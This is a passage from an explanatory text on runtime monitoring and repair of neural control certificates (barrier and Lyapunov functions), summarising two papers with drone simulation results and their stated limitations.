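If the assumed error bound is wrong, a monitor may detect the problem before the plant reaches an unsafe state. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) monitors the certificate as well as the plant, without knowing the plant's equations. The monitor raises an alarm if h or h' + h becomes negative. For stability, it checks whether V decreases, which is useful because a rise in V shows at once that the certificate is wrong, whereas no finite run can show that a plant will never converge.

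The monitor estimates h' from two successive readings. The error is at most half the time between the readings multiplied by the maximum rate at which h' can change. Shorter intervals make the estimate more accurate, but the monitor can still miss a violation smaller than the error. Computing this bound requires some information about the plant's equations, which the monitor does not include.

A second version estimates how soon the plant could reach an unsafe state or violate a barrier condition, given a limit on its acceleration. In simulated runs, it predicted a negative h before it predicted an unsafe state, so it could warn earlier than a monitor that checks only for unsafe states.

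Yu and colleagues then retrain the policy and certificate on the states that triggered alarms. They tested this on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. The original policy was safe 93.99% of the time. Retraining on unsafe states alone raised this to 96.61%, and adding certificate violations raised it to 99.13%. The share of time during which the barrier condition held rose from 45% to 91%.

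The repaired certificate is still not a proof, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no guarantee. The barrier condition fails about 9% of the time. The drone was unsafe 0.87% of the time in the test runs, yet h was never negative, so h must be nonnegative at some unsafe states. Repairing a Lyapunov function was harder. Even after 25,000 monitored runs, V decreased only 91% of the time, up from 83%.

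*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) replaces the checks at single states with small proofs. As the plant moves, a monitor verifies the barrier conditions throughout a region ahead of it. This region is much smaller than the full state space, so the check is fast enough to run during operation. The monitor does not need access to the policy. A successful check guarantees safety only for a limited time ahead. If a check fails, the plant needs a backup policy that is safe from its current state, and that policy needs its own proof.
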